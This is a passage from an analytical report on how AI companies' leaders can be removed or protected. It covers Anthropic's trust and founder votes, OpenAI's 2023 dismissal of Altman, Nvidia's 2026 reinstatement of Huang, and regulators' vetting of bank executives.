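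The voting thresholds matter as much as who can vote. Popular founders could easily win a bare majority of employees, while requiring three-quarters would give the Trust real protection. Stokel-Walker reported that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties, which suggests that the thresholds are high.

If Mowshowitz is right, a dismissal would last only if the staff or enough of the other founders accepted it. The employees would in effect decide a dispute between the Trust and a founder. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023, but their support helped bring Altman back. Anthropic's employees know the leader's conduct better than any trustee does, and many of them joined because they cared about safety. But the chief executive is also their employer, and most of them own stock whose price might fall if the company lost its leader.

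Overruling the Trust would also take time, because a listed company normally has to send shareholders documents and wait weeks for a vote. A board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, so the Trust could act first, and the founders would then have to win a public argument to reverse the decision.

### OpenAI and its Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26 percent of OpenAI and can appoint and remove all of the company's directors under a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. Investors own most of the rest but can't elect directors. Altman received no stock in the restructuring that year, so he has no block of votes to protect him. A majority of the directors could dismiss him, and if they refused, the Foundation could replace them.

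On paper this makes Altman easier to remove than almost any other founder in the industry. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If a majority of directors won't dismiss him, they are unlikely to use the Foundation's power to replace themselves on the company's board. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors, so no outsider can vote them out.

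The Foundation has since become slightly more separate from the company. Stokel-Walker reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also has no vote on the company's board. Both can argue for a change of leadership and vote on who serves as the company's directors, but neither can vote on dismissing Altman as chief executive.

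OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. Under the agreement, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when safety is at issue. The agreement also includes the safety committee's power to halt releases. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks these commitments, but they can't choose or dismiss its leaders. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

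A critic of the structure told Fortune that it wouldn't be surprising if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should the structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Anthropic's experience weakens that worry somewhat, because investors bought about $81 billion of its stock in the public offering alone despite having very little say over the board.

### Meta, Google, xAI and Alibaba

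Mark Zuckerberg's position is the simplest. In 2025 he owned about 13 percent of Meta's stock but had about 61 percent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one. With that ratio, a founder can outvote everyone else with just over one-eleventh of the stock. Meta's directors could legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then replace them and have the new board reappoint him. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and his votes have been enough to defeat the proposals.

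Google DeepMind is part of Google, so Demis Hassabis's superior, Sundar Pichai, can replace him without a board vote. Pichai answers to the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) gives Class B shares ten votes each, Class A shares one and Class C shares none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B stock and together have just over half of the votes. Neither has run the company since 2019, so, unlike at Meta, the people with the final say over the company's leaders do not run it themselves, although the two must agree to use their majority.

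xAI belongs to SpaceX, which Elon Musk also controls. Before SpaceX bought xAI, it reported to the US communications regulator that he owned about 42 percent of its stock and had about 79 percent of the votes. Musk had a large stake in xAI as well, so the purchase is unlikely to have cost him his majority. Directors who dismissed him could expect the same result as Meta's. Outside pressure would have to come from regulators, courts or lenders.

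Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, has an arrangement somewhat like Anthropic's. A group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership, which had 17 members in 2025, can nominate a simple majority of the board. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the Partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Removing this right requires 95 percent of the votes at a shareholder meeting, so a small minority can preserve it. Existing partners elect new ones.

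Alibaba's partners, including chief executive Eddie Wu, are insiders who own stock in the company, whereas Anthropic's trustees are outsiders without a financial interest. The Partnership can remove a chief executive who has lost the confidence of the other senior managers, but it is poorly placed to act when the managers as a group are making a mistake.

### What research shows about extra votes

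In 2025, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades, according to data by finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cited. Among technology companies that went public that year, 15 of 31 did.

Most of the research is about how extra votes affect a company's value to investors. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied American companies with two classes of stock between 1995 and 2002. Insiders' share of the votes at these companies differs from their share of the profits, which let them estimate the effect of each separately. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits, and less when insiders had more votes. A founder who has votes but little stock loses less money from bad decisions than one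 with a large financial stake.

Founders may also be more eager to keep extra votes at certain kinds of company, which would distort the comparison. To allow for this, the three economists predicted which companies would have two classes of shares from facts such as whether the company was named after a person. The estimates were similar but much less certain.

Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that investors at first valued companies that gave some shares extra votes more highly than similar companies, but that this advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This appears to contradict Gompers and his colleagues, but the timing helps explain it, because three years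 is within the period when extra votes seem to do no harm. The founders of the most promising companies can also insist on extra votes, so some of the 19 points probably reflects how good the companies already were.

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that a founder's special insight may be valuable when the company is young, but markets change and the founder ages. Founders also tend to sell stock, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

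Anthropic's Class F share expires when founders leave, not after a set time. Most of the founders are in their thirties and forties, so the share could last for decades. The founders will also have an unusually small financial stake if they keep their pledges. By the reasoning of Gompers and his colleagues, that is bad for investors, but it could benefit the public, because a founder who has given away most of a fortune gains less from releasing a dangerous product early. None of these studies measured harm to outsiders, so they can't show which effect is larger.

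### Are the founders fit stewards?

Anthropic began preparing extra votes for its founders in the summer of 2026 to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The company later asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. In its registration statement, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission."

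Investors can push a company away from its mission. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis cited Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the platform. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the effect on users.

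Before the Class F share, Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, and the Trust chose most of its directors. Under Delaware law, shareholders normally can't sell the company or change its charter without the board's agreement. Without the Class F share, impatient investors could have elected three of the seven directors and embarrassed the company with shareholder proposals, but they couldn't have taken control of the board. The founders' votes therefore add only a little protection against investors and matter more as a check on the Trust.

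That check could be useful. The trustees choose their own successors, and over the years they could become careless or come to think alike. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body, and none of the present trustees built a career in AI. If a future Trust wanted a chief executive who would release models faster, founders who feared the consequences could join with employees to stop it. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Letting others correct the trustees makes the outcome depend less on their character.

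The founders could use the same power when the Trust is right and a founder is wrong. They claim to be the best stewards, but people in their position are badly placed to judge themselves, and nobody screened them for the role. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. A dispute over dismissing a founder would probably arise then.

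Nobody can take away the Anthropic founders' majority of the general vote while enough of them remain, but the Trust can remove Amodei as chief executive if it keeps its four seats filled. Amodei would need the support of his co-founders and employees to fight his removal, while Zuckerberg would not need anyone's support to fight his. Anthropic could make its arrangement safer by barring any founder who faces dismissal from voting on whether to overrule the Trust.

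## What happened when boards acted: OpenAI in 2023 and Nvidia in 2026

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, and the chair of the board said the directors would not reinstate him, but they did so six days later. Nvidia makes chips and is not usually counted as a frontier AI developer, but most developers train their models on its hardware. Like Altman, Huang was a co-founder without a large enough block of votes to protect him.

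### What OpenAI's directors knew

In the fall of 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked there: Altman, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the independent directors needed Sutskever's. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director in writing, without a meeting or advance notice.

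Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo alleging that Altman consistently lied to his executives and set them against one another. He also wrote a memo about Brockman, and he sent both as self-deleting emails because he feared leaks. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation described a file of about 70 pages of internal messages, documents and photos.

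Most of the screenshots in the memo about Altman came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had believed what she told him without checking it with the other people involved, and that much of what he thought he knew was secondhand.

The independent directors also had their own experiences to draw on. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a research paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, and Altman tried to get her off the board. According to press accounts, he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner to go, but when the directors talked to one another, they found that McCauley had not said that.

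### Five days in November

On the evening of November 16 the directors asked Murati to become interim chief executive, and she agreed. Around noon the next day, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was being fired. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and gave no example. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

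Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed him. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's safety practices. Employees had no facts by which to judge the serious accusation against their chief executive. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported that the directors felt unable to explain themselves without exposing Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence and was now running the company.

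Investors began pressing for Altman's return within a day. On November 18 the directors agreed in principle to resign, but the two sides missed their deadline. Murati planned to rehire Altman and Brockman while the directors looked for another chief executive. At least two technology executives turned the directors down, and Dario Amodei declined to discuss a deal that might have merged OpenAI with Anthropic. Late on November 19 the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. According to Bloomberg, Shear said he would not stay unless the directors explained Altman's dismissal to him in writing.

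Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. On November 20, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. Sutskever also signed the letter and publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal.

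Microsoft's offer made leaving OpenAI less risky for each employee. Suppose an employee's job and shares are worth 100 if all their colleagues stay, and lose value in proportion to the share of colleagues who leave. If the employee's best outside offer is worth 40, leaving makes sense only if they expect more than 60 percent of their colleagues to go. An offer worth 80 lowers that threshold to 20 percent. Once hundreds of people sign a letter threatening to leave, everyone can see that the threshold has been passed. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rival employer can make discontented employees' threat to quit credible.

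The employees also had other motives for signing. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Toner later said that many had also feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The fact that 97 percent signed is therefore better evidence of what the staff were prepared to do than of what they thought of the accusations.

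Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors held a majority on the four-person board, and nobody could legally force them to give in, so they were able to bargain. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

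### The review and the later evidence

The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

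The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal leaves open whether the directors were right, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it doesn't have to. Outsiders can't look further because, according to the New Yorker, there is no written report. Altman told the magazine that the new directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. Avoiding a written report reduces the risk of leaks and lawsuits, but leaves later directors and regulators with nothing to check. Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI published the summary, less than four months after giving up his seat.

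More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit purpose went to trial. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for its internal safety board to review a new model, and that this was untrue. Altman defended his honesty in his own testimony. On May 18 the jury ruled against Musk, finding that he had sued too late. It did not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with his board.

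The table sets out the main allegations made since the dismissal, with the replies to them.

| Allegation | Who made it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund | Toner, 2024 | OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund |
| He gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes | Toner, 2024 | Taylor answered that safety concerns had not driven the dismissal, according to the outside review |
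| Two executives reported "psychological abuse" by him to the board | Toner, 2024 | Taylor and Summers wrote that they had found him forthcoming, and collegial with his managers |
| He misrepresented McCauley's view in order to remove Toner | Press accounts, from 2023 | Altman said in 2024 that he should have handled his dispute with Toner with more grace |
| He told Murati something untrue about a safety review | Murati, under oath, 2026 | Altman defended his honesty in his own testimony |

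Several of these people had lost a fight with Altman or, like Murati, gone on to found a competitor. But Murati had also worked for his return in 2023, so a grudge doesn't easily explain her testimony. Sutskever relied on her for his memo, so the memo and her account should not count as two separate sources. The directors' accounts are more independent because they describe their own dealings with Altman, and they also allege that he told different people different things. That is enough to justify a board in asking hard questions. Whether it justified dismissal depends on details that only the people involved, and perhaps WilmerHale, have seen.

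### The view that the board was wrong

The best argument against the directors is that they never put the accusations to Altman, relied on a memo whose author had not checked its main source, and misjudged how staff and investors would react. Sutskever himself said in his deposition that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, also thought the motive was wrong and blamed the directors' sympathy for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and in which many people worry about AI. Toner and McCauley maintained in 2024 that the dismissal had been justified.

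Altman has accepted some of the blame. In a January 2025 essay he called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included." In April 2026, after the New Yorker article, he wrote that he was not proud of being averse to conflict or of handling the dispute with the board badly. Avoiding conflict would be a more innocent explanation for telling people what they want to hear, but the habit would be a problem for a board that depends on accurate information, whatever the cause.

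OpenAI's success since then doesn't settle whether the directors were right to remove Altman, because their duty was to the nonprofit's mission and they never claimed he was bad at building a business.

### Nvidia's eleven days

According to AsiaOne's *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), The New York Times reported that Huang had told Nvidia's board of an intimate relationship with a business executive who, US intelligence had determined, was gathering information for Beijing. On November 8, Huang apologized to employees in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company* for being unfaithful to his wife, and Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate. The board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised, and that it had confidence in Huang.

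Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the spying allegation "groundless" and a smear, according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026).

According to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, on November 10 to lead the investigation. Two days later Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director. Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the directors had asked him to go. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a former head of the software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. By then reports had also emerged of affairs with two Nvidia employees, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026). US intelligence agencies were still trying to determine what ties the executive had to China's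 security ministry and what information she might have passed on.

Nvidia employees quickly organized for Huang's return. *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (Lilly, 2026) describes a flood of messages to an internal suggestion box. An open letter collected more than 150,000 signatures, including Musk's (Evertiq, *Open letter demands Nvidia's board bring back Jensen Huang*, 2026). Its organizers said that more than 7,500 signatories worked at Nvidia, though nobody could verify this. Even if they all did, they made up roughly a fifth of the workforce, a much smaller share than at OpenAI. *Nvidia employee warns of 'irreplaceable' talent exodus if Jensen Huang not reinstated* (Borja, 2026) reports that an internal letter also warned the directors that irreplaceable employees were thinking of leaving.

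The board at first refused to reinstate Huang. On November 17 Nvidia set up a standing board committee on national security and export controls. Huang said that day that he would be "honored" to return (Bond and Ruwitch, 2026, *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Jones opened the company's investor call by saying that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO," and he refused to take questions about it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback*). The board had hired the search firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a successor. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi put Huang's chance of getting the job at 9 percent.

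Nvidia's share price then fell sharply. On Sunday, November 22, President Donald Trump wrote that he hoped the company would take Huang back. On Monday Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to do so. It said that after several meetings with Huang the directors were satisfied with his candor and ability to lead, and that input from senior US officials had made them confident his return posed no national security risk.

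Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and that Nvidia should continue investigating its compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). He also said he had "convinced" the board (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia's shares were up about 34 percent by midday. Investors had valued the company at about $3.8 trillion the week before, so the gain was probably around a trillion dollars.

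The directors plan to finish their investigation despite reinstating Huang, who has promised to cooperate. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, has opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nolan cited. The directors' conduct is also under scrutiny, according to Oneindia's *Nvidia Board Joins Jensen Huang Under Scrutiny After Reinstating Embattled CEO* (2026).

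The government's assurance is useful to a board because intelligence agencies know things that directors can't find out. But officials have not published their reasons, and they answer to a president who was publicly campaigning for Huang's return. The assurance is also narrow. A foreign service may have tried to recruit or exploit someone even when there is no evidence of a crime, and the assurance doesn't address whether a chief executive is allowed to have relationships with his own employees. Nvidia did not mention those reported relationships when it announced his return.

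### Who decided

In both cases the directors had the legal power to keep the leader out, but they gave way to people who had no vote on the matter. Huang owned less than 4 percent of Nvidia's stock, with one vote a share, so he could not replace the board the way Mark Zuckerberg could replace Meta's.

At OpenAI, the pressure on the board came from the employees and from Microsoft, which offered them jobs. At Nvidia, staff support was less overwhelming, and shareholders and the president had more influence. The directors could have waited for their investigation to finish, so Dan Ives, a technology analyst, overstated the case when he told Nolan that the board "knew it had no choice." But if they had waited, each further fall in the share price would have looked like their fault.

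Outsiders can't easily tell how much the directors changed their minds and how much they gave in. Between November 17 and 23 they spoke with Huang several times and heard from officials, and either could have removed an honest doubt. If they feared he was a security risk, they had good reason to want him gone and then to take him back once they learned he wasn't. But they announced on the 17th that the question was closed, before they had the information they later said had reopened it.

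The directors gained something both times. OpenAI's directors obtained an investigation and a board that excluded Altman for a few months. Nvidia's directors all kept their seats, Jones remained chair, and the company said it would hire a chief compliance officer who would report to a board committee. These controls may matter more than the resignation if they last, because a company can use them every day without having to win a public fight.

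### Can mission guardians defeat their own purpose?

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think the OpenAI episode shows a general weakness in mission guardians. In a 2026 paper that Gioino described, they call it "Ben & Jerry's risk," after the ice cream company. They argue that guardians who can override investors may hurt those investors badly and then bring about the result they were trying to prevent.

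When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. In July 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of its Israeli manufacturer. Customers organized boycotts in response, and several US states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

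In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli manufacturer permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, overriding the directors who had tried to stop those sales. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business. It also replaced Ben & Jerry's chief executive, which the independent board said was punishment for supporting the brand's activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield later quit.

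Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead the company safely. Altman is still there, but the directors who tried to remove him and many of the researchers who worried most about safety are gone. Fried told Gioino that he wasn't calling the directors bad people, but that they had achieved the opposite of their mission. He prefers to let a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, because guardians who know they can be dismissed will back down before going too far. He and Reiter also point out that Sutskever and Murati each left OpenAI and founded a company without a mission guardian.

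Their argument is strong on one point. A guardian's last resort is to let the company suffer, which serves the mission only if the company's technology and staff can't move elsewhere. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives in 2023 that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But Microsoft had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and was offering to hire its staff. If OpenAI had collapsed, the same people would probably have gone on to work on the same models without a nonprofit in charge.

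The rest of the argument is weaker. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, and Anthropic's have never faced a test. Ben & Jerry's is also weak evidence of how much guardians cost investors. Unilever warned about rising costs three days after the Israel announcement, and its shares dropped in January 2022 when investors learned that it had tried to buy a large consumer health business. Those events caused some of the billions in losses. Ben & Jerry's independent directors also never had the power to choose the company's leader, so their defeat is weak evidence about guardians who do.

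Nvidia has no mission guardian. Its directors answer to ordinary shareholders, yet they still reversed themselves within days. This suggests that OpenAI's directors failed mostly because it is hard to remove a founder whom staff and investors consider irreplaceable, and only partly because they were protecting a mission. Guardians do have an extra difficulty, since they may want to act when profits are good and investors have the least reason to support them.

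Under Fried's remedy, investors could dismiss the guardians, so the guardians would give way whenever a safety measure was expensive enough, and those are the cases they exist for. The remedy might still be better if guardians with more power would only use it badly. But guardians could also learn from OpenAI to prepare properly, which would reduce the risk without weakening their powers. It isn't known whether OpenAI would be safer today if the directors had never acted. Researchers had left over safety before 2023, including those who founded Anthropic, and others might have left anyway.

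### What makes a removal last

Boards have sometimes permanently removed a chief executive in similar circumstances. In 2017 Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick resigned after a former engineer's public account of sexual harassment led to an outside investigation, and after five large investors demanded that he leave. In 2019 McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook, a hired manager, for a relationship with an employee.

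| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 | Uber, 2017 | McDonald's, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who left | Co-founder | Co-founder | Co-founder | Hired manager |
| What the public knew of the reasons | A charge of poor candor, with no examples | Press reports; the company gave no reason | Months of published complaints and an outside review | A stated breach of company policy |
| Replacement | Two interim chiefs in three days | Finance chief, as interim | A group of executives for about two months | A permanent successor the same day |
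| Main investors or partners | Pressed for his return | Many wanted him back | Demanded that he go | Did not organize against the board |
| Staff | 97 percent threatened to leave | Campaigned for his return | More than 1,000 petitioned for his return | No large protest |
| Result | Back in 5 days | Back in 11 days | Stayed out | Stayed out |

Four well-known cases can't prove what makes the difference, but we can check some plausible ideas against them. The first is that a board needs evidence it can show. OpenAI's directors had a long memo but could not use it because they had not agreed with their main witness on whether they could name her. A board in that position should ask its witnesses beforehand what they will stand behind, and hire an outside firm that will put its findings in writing. Meanwhile, it can suspend the leader on full pay. Suspension gives the leader time to campaign,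 but Altman and Huang found time anyway, and directors can end a suspension more easily than they can reverse a dismissal.

Evidence can also get stronger after a board acts. McDonald's directors later found signs that Easterbrook had lied to them about other relationships. The company sued him and recovered more than $100 million.

A ready successor helps, though Uber managed without one. It matters more that the successor will stay when people object. Murati accepted the job at OpenAI and within two days was trying to bring Altman back. Directors should ask candidates what they would do if half the staff threatened to leave, and should keep a second candidate in reserve. Kress never publicly wavered at Nvidia, but she was an interim leader whose board was visibly searching for someone else.

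Support from investors and business partners seems to matter most. Uber's staff petition failed because investors wanted Kalanick out, and he resigned even though he and his allies held a majority of the votes. OpenAI's directors told Microsoft, their most important partner, almost nothing, and it became Altman's best ally. A board can't consult every partner in advance because the news might leak, but OpenAI's could have told Nadella a day earlier, with evidence, or waited to fire Altman until employees had sold their shares. For an AI developer today, cloud companies are the partners most worth talking to, because they could hire the staff and supply them with computing power.

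Removing a leader's title is also not enough if the leader keeps other power. Kalanick stayed on Uber's board and, three months after resigning, appointed two new directors without warning the rest of the board. Uber then ended the extra votes attached to its founders' shares as part of a large investment deal. A board that dismisses a founder should decide at the same time what happens to the founder's board seat, votes and informal access to staff.

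Research partly supports boards' fear of losing a founder. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied young Norwegian companies whose founders died, and found that sales were about 60 percent lower a few years later than at similar companies. But death is the harshest kind of departure because it allows no handover. Michael Ewens and Matt Marx studied American start-ups whose investors had replaced a founder. These companies did worse than others, but struggling companies are more likely to replace their founders. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in state laws on whether executives may join a competitor, which made outside managers easier or harder to hire. They found that replacing founders improved results.

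The benefit they found depends on suitable managers being available, which is a reason to prepare a successor. The evidence comes from start-ups where investors wanted the replacement, so it applies better to Uber than to OpenAI.

Bringing a leader back also looks risky. Christopher Bingham and colleagues compared 167 chief executives who returned to a job they had once held with thousands of first-time chief executives at large American companies between 1992 and 2017. Share returns were about 10 percentage points a year lower under the returning executives. Most of them had been away for years and often came back because the company was in trouble, which probably explains part of the gap. Altman and Huang had been gone for days and returned to fast-growing businesses, and there are too few cases like theirs to study.

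Such a return gives more reason to worry about oversight than about profits. Sutskever and Murati had both left OpenAI by the end of 2024, and of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo still had a seat. Anyone at the company considering a complaint about the chief executive knows what happened to the people who complained before. Directors who can't meet the conditions for a lasting removal may therefore do better to start with smaller steps that a leader's supporters are less likely to fight, such as requiring board approval for major releases or giving safety staff a direct line to an independent director.

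## How governments vet leaders in banking, nuclear power and defence

Some regulators can keep a leader out of a job even when staff and investors want that person back, which the directors of OpenAI and Nvidia could not do. Governments have taken this power mainly in industries where one person's dishonesty or recklessness can hurt many people outside the company. The table compares five systems, four of them American.

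| System | Whom it covers | Who decides | How often | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK banks and insurers | Chief executive, other top managers, chairs of the board and its main committees | Two financial regulators | Before appointment, then a yearly review by the company | The person can't take or keep the post |
| US banks | Officers, directors, employees and controlling shareholders | Federal bank regulators | Mostly after suspected misconduct | Removal and a ban from the whole industry |
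| US defense contractors | The most senior manager, security officers and others with influence | Government security agencies | Before access to secrets, then continuously | The company can't do classified work unless it replaces or excludes the person |
| US nuclear power plants | Anyone who can enter sensitive areas alone or affect plant systems | The plant's operator, under federal rules | Yearly, with deeper checks every three to five years | No access to any plant |
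| US nuclear weapons | Military personnel who handle or control the weapons | Their commander | Continuously | Transfer to other duties |

### Senior managers at British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior British bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to group decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, described the regime in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Nobody may take one of the top posts without approval from the PRA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or both.

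Approval depends on a fit-and-proper test, a regulator's check that a person is suitable for a senior post. The FCA's *Assessing fitness and propriety* lists three main considerations: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. The company collects references and a criminal record check before applying to the regulators.

Each senior manager also has a written statement of the duties he or she is personally responsible for. If something goes seriously wrong in one of those areas, the regulators can ask whether the manager took reasonable steps to prevent it. They can then fine the manager, withdraw their approval or ban them from the industry.

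Formal refusals are rare. The PRA approved 1,146 of the 1,360 applications it received between September 2019 and September 2020, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*. It interviewed about 5 percent of applicants and had not yet formally rejected anyone. Companies had withdrawn some of the other 214 applications and some were probably still pending, so the PRA turned away at most 16 percent and probably far fewer.

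The FCA's *Theme 1* reports the same pattern for 2025/26. Most applications succeed, and companies withdraw more of them than the FCA refuses. Withdrawals of all kinds, including those of companies' own license applications, fell from 809 to 389 in two years, which the FCA attributes to better preparation. These figures are consistent with companies putting forward only strong candidates because they expect scrutiny, but also with the test being easy to pass.

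In the PRA's survey, 94 percent of senior managers and about 95 percent of companies reported that the regime had improved behavior. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than a tenth of the companies concerned. A larger problem is that the PRA was asking companies it regulates whether its own rules had worked.

Simmons & Simmons noted that companies had reported only 16 conduct-rule breaches by senior managers in about four and a half years, with some 7,850 approvals in force. That is roughly one report for every 2,200 years of service, and even the PRA wasn't sure the reporting worked as intended. The PRA also couldn't compare Britain with other countries, because few had tried anything similar for long enough.

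Individual cases provide firmer evidence. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but they let him keep his job. He resigned in November 2021 after seeing the regulators' preliminary findings on how he had described his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2023 the FCA decided to ban him, concluding that he had recklessly approved a letter that misled it. Staley denied intending to mislead anyone. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced the accompanying fine.

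The FCA could point to a particular letter, so it didn't have to judge Staley's character in general. The earlier case is less reassuring for anyone who wants a similar system at AI developers, because he kept his job after trying to unmask a whistleblower.

The British government now wants regulators to approve fewer senior appointments in advance. In April 2026, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* set out plans to let companies notify regulators of some appointments instead of seeking approval. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) reported widespread support for a simpler system that kept the benefits of the current one. Companies also now have 12 weeks to apply for approval of a senior manager, according to the FCA. This helps when a post falls vacant suddenly, and an AI developer would need a similar rule. OpenAI had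 three chief executives in three days in 2023, too quickly for any regulator to have vetted them.

### Removing American bankers

American regulators check new bank leaders in advance mainly when a bank is already in trouble. A bank with too little capital must notify its regulator before it adds a director or senior executive (OpenJurist). The regulator can object if the appointment would not be in the best interests of depositors or the public (FindLaw, *Agency disapproval of directors and senior executive officers of insured depository institutions*).

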